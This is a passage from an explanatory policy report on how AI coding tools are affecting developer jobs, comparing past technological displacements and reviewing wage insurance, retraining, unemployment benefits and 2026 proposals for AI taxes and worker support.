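Older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier slumps but not since 2022, although their 2% gain could be chance. There has also been no recession this time. In three-year periods outside the 2008–09 recession, the figure in the last row was usually between −8% and +9%, so −16% is unusual without a recession.

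The exposure scores may partly reflect other differences between these industries. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random among industries in the same broad sector, they got a gap this large about 12% of the time. They also used the same Census records as Tucker, which don't separate developers from their employers' other staff.

Young developers might eventually catch up, as the Canadian graduates did, if this turns out to be an ordinary slump despite its unusual cause and employers start hiring beginners again.

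### The episodes side by side

| Episode | Speed | Who lost most | Length of the loss | Alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone operators, United States | Minutes in each city, about 60 years nationally | Existing operators over 25 | Ten years or more | Office work and restaurants, mainly for younger women |
| Hand-loom weavers, Britain | About 30 years | Existing weavers and those who kept joining | Decades | Few, and badly paid |
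| Typists, United States | More than 20 years | Probably people who would have entered | Unknown | Other office work |
| Dot-com recruits, France | A boom of a few years | People hired in the boom | Fifteen years or more | Many, and most stayed in work |
| Offshored programmers, United States | About five years | Probably those doing routine coding | Unknown | Software engineering |
| Flash developers | A few years | Specialists with no other skill to sell | Short for most | Other programming |
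| Automation, Netherlands | Bursts of spending | Established staff | Five years or more | Other employers |
| Robots, Germany | About 20 years | Young entrants | Unknown | Service jobs |
| AI coding tools, United States | Four years so far | Junior developers | Unknown | Other office jobs, many of them also exposed to AI |

Judging by who has lost out so far, AI coding tools are affecting developers much as robots affected German workers, and probably as automation affected typists. In both cases, employers shrank the job mostly by not hiring. If agents can do the whole job, the automation of telephone exchanges is a better guide. There, existing workers lost the most, especially those who had been in the job longest.

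Whether displaced workers can find other work seems to matter more than how fast their old work disappears. Flash disappeared faster than hand-weaving, but its loss did far less harm because Flash developers could move to other programming within months, while weavers had almost nowhere to go. For developers, the important question is therefore which jobs employers will still be hiring for.

### Other office jobs

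AI differs most from the earlier technologies in how widely it applies. Dial telephones eliminated one job, and a young woman who could no longer become an operator could still learn to type. Amodei expects AI to also affect the other office jobs a developer might turn to.

A century ago, clerical and customer-facing jobs absorbed people who would otherwise have become telephone operators. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) presents some evidence that these jobs are already shrinking for young workers. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of American workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of growth in AI's capabilities in the occupation. Unemployment among young workers in those occupations didn't rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers rather than dismissing people.

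Total employment in the exposed occupations hardly changed, so the fall did not affect all workers in them. An experienced developer may still find another kind of office work, but a graduate without experience faces the same obstacle in several occupations. Jobs that need physical presence, such as nursing or the skilled trades, are less exposed, but they require new training and often pay less than software development.

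AI coding tools also reach every city at the same time, so developers can't move to one without them. Older telephone operators were more likely to move away after their city switched to dial, and for decades some places still didn't have it.

### The speed of improvement

Earlier machines improved slowly enough for people to anticipate their effects. According to Allen, the first commercially successful power loom, of 1802, worked at about half the speed of a good hand weaver. Power looms matched that weaver's speed by about 1820 and reached three times it by 1860. The improvement in AI coding that Amodei describes took about two years.

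Retraining is riskier when the technology changes quickly. A Flash developer who learned another programming language in 2011 could expect to use it for years, but a developer who spends 2027 learning to check the work of coding agents may find in 2028 that the agents need much less checking.

Speed also affects whether new jobs appear in time. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) studied American industries as computers spread from 1978 to 1998. By 1982, established firms in the industries most exposed to automation had lost jobs, while new firms there had added very few. New firms seem to have made up more of the loss by 1998, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

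In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid working hours across the economy by 4.6%. If companies adopt the same gain over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including that existing products can eventually expand and new ones can appear. American records up to early 2026 show no link between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs it gained or lost. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this at the current pace of adoption, but that the records would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

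In some ways developers are better placed than the weavers, who couldn't buy a steam-powered mill. In 1780, cotton spinners complained to Parliament that small hand machines were "in the Hands of the Poor" and factory machines mostly in the hands of the rich. A developer can subscribe to the same coding agent as a large company and sell the result to a customer. That protects her only while customers still want to pay a person to direct the agent and one person can afford the most capable versions.

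## Who could be made to share the cost

In many American states, unemployment insurance replaces little of a developer's pay, and graduates who never found a first job usually get nothing. Workers therefore bear most of the loss, and people disagree about whether employers, AI companies or taxpayers should cover some of it.

### The case for each payer

Opponents of taxing AI use argue that it would make software more expensive, reduce demand for it and send business to countries without the tax. *Democrats pivot on AI*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes one senator's levy plan as a shift from regulating AI towards redistribution, and says the plan has too little detail to judge.

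A tax that slows adoption of AI coding tools would reduce the number of developer jobs if the price elasticity of demand for software is above 1 and save some jobs if it is below 1. Customers would pay more either way. The estimates are close to 1, so they don't settle which effect the tax would have on jobs.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that workers recover only about 25% of the relative wage losses from AI by changing occupation, so leaving the loss with them matters more than it would if they could easily move to other work.

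The argument for charging employers is that they choose to cut the jobs and keep the saved salaries. American states already charge them a little, by raising the unemployment insurance tax on employers whose former staff claim more benefits. California taxes only the first $7,000 of each salary, at a basic rate of no more than 6.2%, so an employer pays at most $434 a year per worker. An employer that stops hiring pays nothing extra. Higher charges might protect existing staff, but they could also make employers more reluctant to hire beginners.

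Supporters of levies on AI companies say that those who profit from the technology should pay for the harm. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) warns that AI will "turn a couple of billionaires into trillionaires but leave millions without work". Casar also objects that the tax system favours automation, since an employer pays payroll tax on a salary but not on an AI subscription. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds an economic argument, with a model in which companies automate too much because each one ignores the sales that other companies lose when its former staff have less to spend. The problem shrinks as workers recover more of their lost income through new jobs or wage insurance.

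The weakness of this case is that Copilot explained only between a tenth and a half of the fall in technical hiring at the large companies Raymond and Dillon studied, and it is hard to charge AI companies for the rest.

Taxpayers could pay, and no one would have to determine whether AI caused a particular job loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. But many of the taxpayers who would fund it earn much less than developers do.

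### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the gap when a displaced worker's new job pays less than the old one. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs because of international trade. According to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, workers aged 50 or over could receive up to half the difference in pay for up to two years, without having to retrain.

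Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, linked TAA petitions to Census records and compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Those who qualified were roughly 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, and earned about $18,000 more over four years. Most of the extra earnings came from less time out of work. Hyman and colleagues also calculate that the scheme paid for itself, even on conservative assumptions.

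NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* raises the worry that a subsidy could push people into poor jobs and leave them badly paid once it ends. The higher long-run earnings suggest that the benefit of returning to work sooner outweighed any such harm. But the evidence comes from workers around 50 who had lost jobs to trade, and younger developers may respond differently.

Developers would need more generous wage insurance than TAA's, which paid nothing to anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year and capped the total at $10,000. The developer in the worked example loses $26,000 in her second year and $19,500 in her third because her next job pays less. Without those limits, wage insurance would pay her half of those two losses, or $22,750, out of a five-year loss of $123,500. It would not cover the months before she found the job. It would also exclude freelancers who earn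 less without changing jobs, and graduates who have no old salary to insure.

### Retraining, and whether software is an "article"

TAA mainly offered paid training, with income support that continued after ordinary unemployment benefits ran out. Benjamin Hyman, one of the wage-insurance researchers, estimated its effect in a 2018 paper by comparing workers whose petitions went to Labor Department investigators with higher and lower approval rates. Workers whose petitions succeeded gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions were denied. By then, they no longer earned more per year.

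Federal retraining that isn't tied to trade looks less promising. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found that it rarely moved people into more skilled work and that many participants returned to their old field. Their pay often rose, but possibly only because it had been unusually low when they enrolled. Employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, had the best results.

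Programmers whose jobs moved abroad after 2000 at first struggled to qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The law covered workers whose employer produced an "article", and the Labor Department counted software as an article only if it came on a physical medium such as a disk. It therefore refused programmers whose code was sent over a network.

Some of them sued. The US Court of International Trade, which reviews such refusals, repeatedly sent cases back to the department. In a case brought by former employees of Electronic Data Systems, the court found that the law did not require an article to be a physical object. In 2006, when the department reconsidered a claim from former staff of Computer Sciences Corporation, it changed its policy and accepted that software was an article however a company delivered it. By then the number of American programmers had fallen by about 140,000.

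Congress extended Trade Adjustment Assistance to service workers in 2009, which helped people who supported software without producing it, but later let that extension lapse more than once. The whole programme stopped taking new groups of workers on 1 July 2022, so a developer whose job moves to Bangalore in 2026 can't use it.

An AI version of TAA would probably raise a similar dispute over whether AI caused a particular layoff. An official would have to decide, for example, whether Block's cuts came from its AI tools or from over-hiring.

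### Pandemic benefits for the self-employed

From March 2020 to September 2021, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance paid people whom ordinary unemployment insurance excludes, such as freelancers and people with too little work history, including some graduates whose first job offer had fallen through because of the pandemic. It is therefore the best American precedent for paying benefits to developers who have never had an employer.

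The programme was also hard to run because states had no payroll records for freelancers, and at first they relied largely on claimants' own statements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that all the pandemic unemployment programmes together lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud.

Critics argued that the benefits kept people from working. About half the states ended them early, in the summer of 2021. The economists Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and their colleagues used bank records to follow people who had been receiving benefits that April. In the states that stopped early, the share still receiving benefits fell by 35 percentage points more than in the other states, while the share with a job rose by only 4.4 points more. That is roughly one more person in work for every eight who lost benefits. The results cover all the pandemic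 benefits, not only those for freelancers, and come from an unusual job market.

### Proposals in late 2026

Several members of Congress have proposed taxes on AI companies, wider benefits or both. The table draws on Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), Brown's *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2026) and Senate documents.

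| Proposal | Sponsor | Status | Whom it would reach | Whom it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act: employers report AI layoffs | Senators Warner and Hawley; Representatives Horsford and Jacobs and Delegate Moylan | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 | Nobody directly, since it only collects data | Everyone who needs income |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act: one-time 50% tax, paid in shares | Senator Sanders | Introduced June 2026; no co-sponsors by late September | Taxpayers in general, through dividends | Nobody in particular, but laid-off developers would get no extra |
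| AI Tax and Work Protection Act: tax on AI sales to fund public jobs | Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Introduced August 2026 | People who want jobs in building, infrastructure or care | Developers who want to stay in software |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act: three technology taxes to fund training and benefits | Senator Kelly | Introduced September 2026; no co-sponsors then | Laid-off employees and people entering the funded jobs | Graduates who want a software job |
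| Ready to Work Act: paid jobs for the long-term unemployed | Senator Van Hollen | Announced September 2026 | People who have been out of work for a long time | People who have taken worse jobs |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act: wider unemployment insurance | Senators Wyden, Schumer, Bennet and Warren | Draft released October 2026 | Laid-off employees, freelancers and probably new graduates | Graduates who have taken other work |

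Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

#### Reporting and notice

States have moved faster on reporting. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes a California law, SB 951, that from July 2027 will require employers to tell staff when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. A similar rule took effect in Connecticut in October 2026.

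Since 2025, New York has asked employers on its layoff notices whether AI contributed to the cuts. According to Giella, no employer cited AI in the year after the change. Yet employers across the country attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. A company may be willing to cite AI to investors but reluctant to do so on a government form, especially when the rules don't define an AI-related layoff.

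Layoff notices don't show jobs that companies leave unfilled, which account for most of the loss so far. Another New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, might show more because it would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. As of the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), its sponsors, including State Senator Michelle Hinchey, were still urging the governor to sign it.

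Longer notice of layoffs would give workers more pay as well as more warning. New York and New Jersey already require 90 days' notice before a large layoff, compared with 60 under federal law, and New Jersey also requires a week's severance pay for each year of service. The extra month is worth about $10,800 to a developer earning $130,000 a year. It would help H-1B workers most, because they could use it to look for a new sponsor. Notice laws don't help freelancers or new graduates, and they generally exempt small layoffs.

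#### Levies on AI use

Casar would tax AI companies on either the value of the tokens (small units of text that models process) they sell or their revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. Osmonbekov reports that the rates would start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue and rise once national unemployment passed 5%.

At those rates, the tax would barely affect a choice between a developer and an agent. An employer pays about $9,900 in payroll tax on a $130,000 salary. Even if the AI company passed on the whole 3%, a customer would have to spend about $330,000 a year on AI to pay that much in AI tax. The tax would mainly raise money, so fears that this bill would eliminate many jobs or much cheap software seem exaggerated at its starting rates.

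The trigger is also poorly suited to developers. If 500,000 of them lost their jobs and none found another, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.3 points from 4.3% and would still be below 5%.

Kelly would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. His office had not given an estimate of the revenue when Roll Call asked. Sanders's fund would pay everyone the same amount, whether or not they had lost a job. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of his bill, cites Alaska's oil-funded version, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. A payment of that size would cover about 2% of the $52,000 the developer in the worked example loses in her first year.

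#### Wider unemployment insurance

The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft U.S. Senate bill, would require states to pay at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and replace 75% of earlier wages, up to each state's maximum. The maximum matters more for developers, and the bill would raise it to at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. If Florida's average is about $1,300, the developer on $130,000 could claim $867 a week. Over 21 weeks she would get $18,200 instead of $3,300, or 35% of her lost pay instead of 6%. Developers in Washington would gain little because the state's maximum is already close to two-thirds of its average wage.

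The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes two further payments. "Transition Wages" would support people displaced by AI while they retrain, which again raises the problem of proving that AI caused the job loss. A jobseeker's allowance would go to people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, including gig workers. Wyden also released a draft tax on data centres to fund help for workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, expects the benefits bill to struggle in the Republican-controlled Finance Committee.

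### People who are never hired

The jobseeker's allowance is the clearest attempt to reach graduates without a work record. An earlier version of the bill set it at $250 a week and covered new entrants to the labour force (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). At that rate, 26 weeks of payments would total $6,500, enough to extend a job search by a few months.

The allowance would stop helping a graduate once she took a job outside software, even one that paid $30,000 a year less. Wage insurance wouldn't help her either. Measures that pay people for being out of work don't reach graduates who have taken worse jobs, and nobody has counted how many such graduates there are.

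Paid entry-level jobs would address the loss more directly. Kelly's bill would fund some, but in work that relies on physical presence and personal relationships. Britain is planning a broader guarantee for young people who are neither working nor studying, about a million people aged 16 to 24. The government backed the plan's main principles on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Backs Core Milburn Reforms, Sets Out Welfare Plans in Stages* (2026), and will publish full proposals in 2027. A 22-year-old computer science graduate without work could fall within the target group, but a 25-year-old or a graduate already working in a shop would not.

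The government could also help employers pay to train beginners. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler have proposed a tax credit for 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to Osmonbekov. A company could presumably claim it for training a newly hired junior developer. But $2,500 is under 3% of a $90,000 starting salary, so it would probably persuade few companies to hire a beginner they didn't already want.
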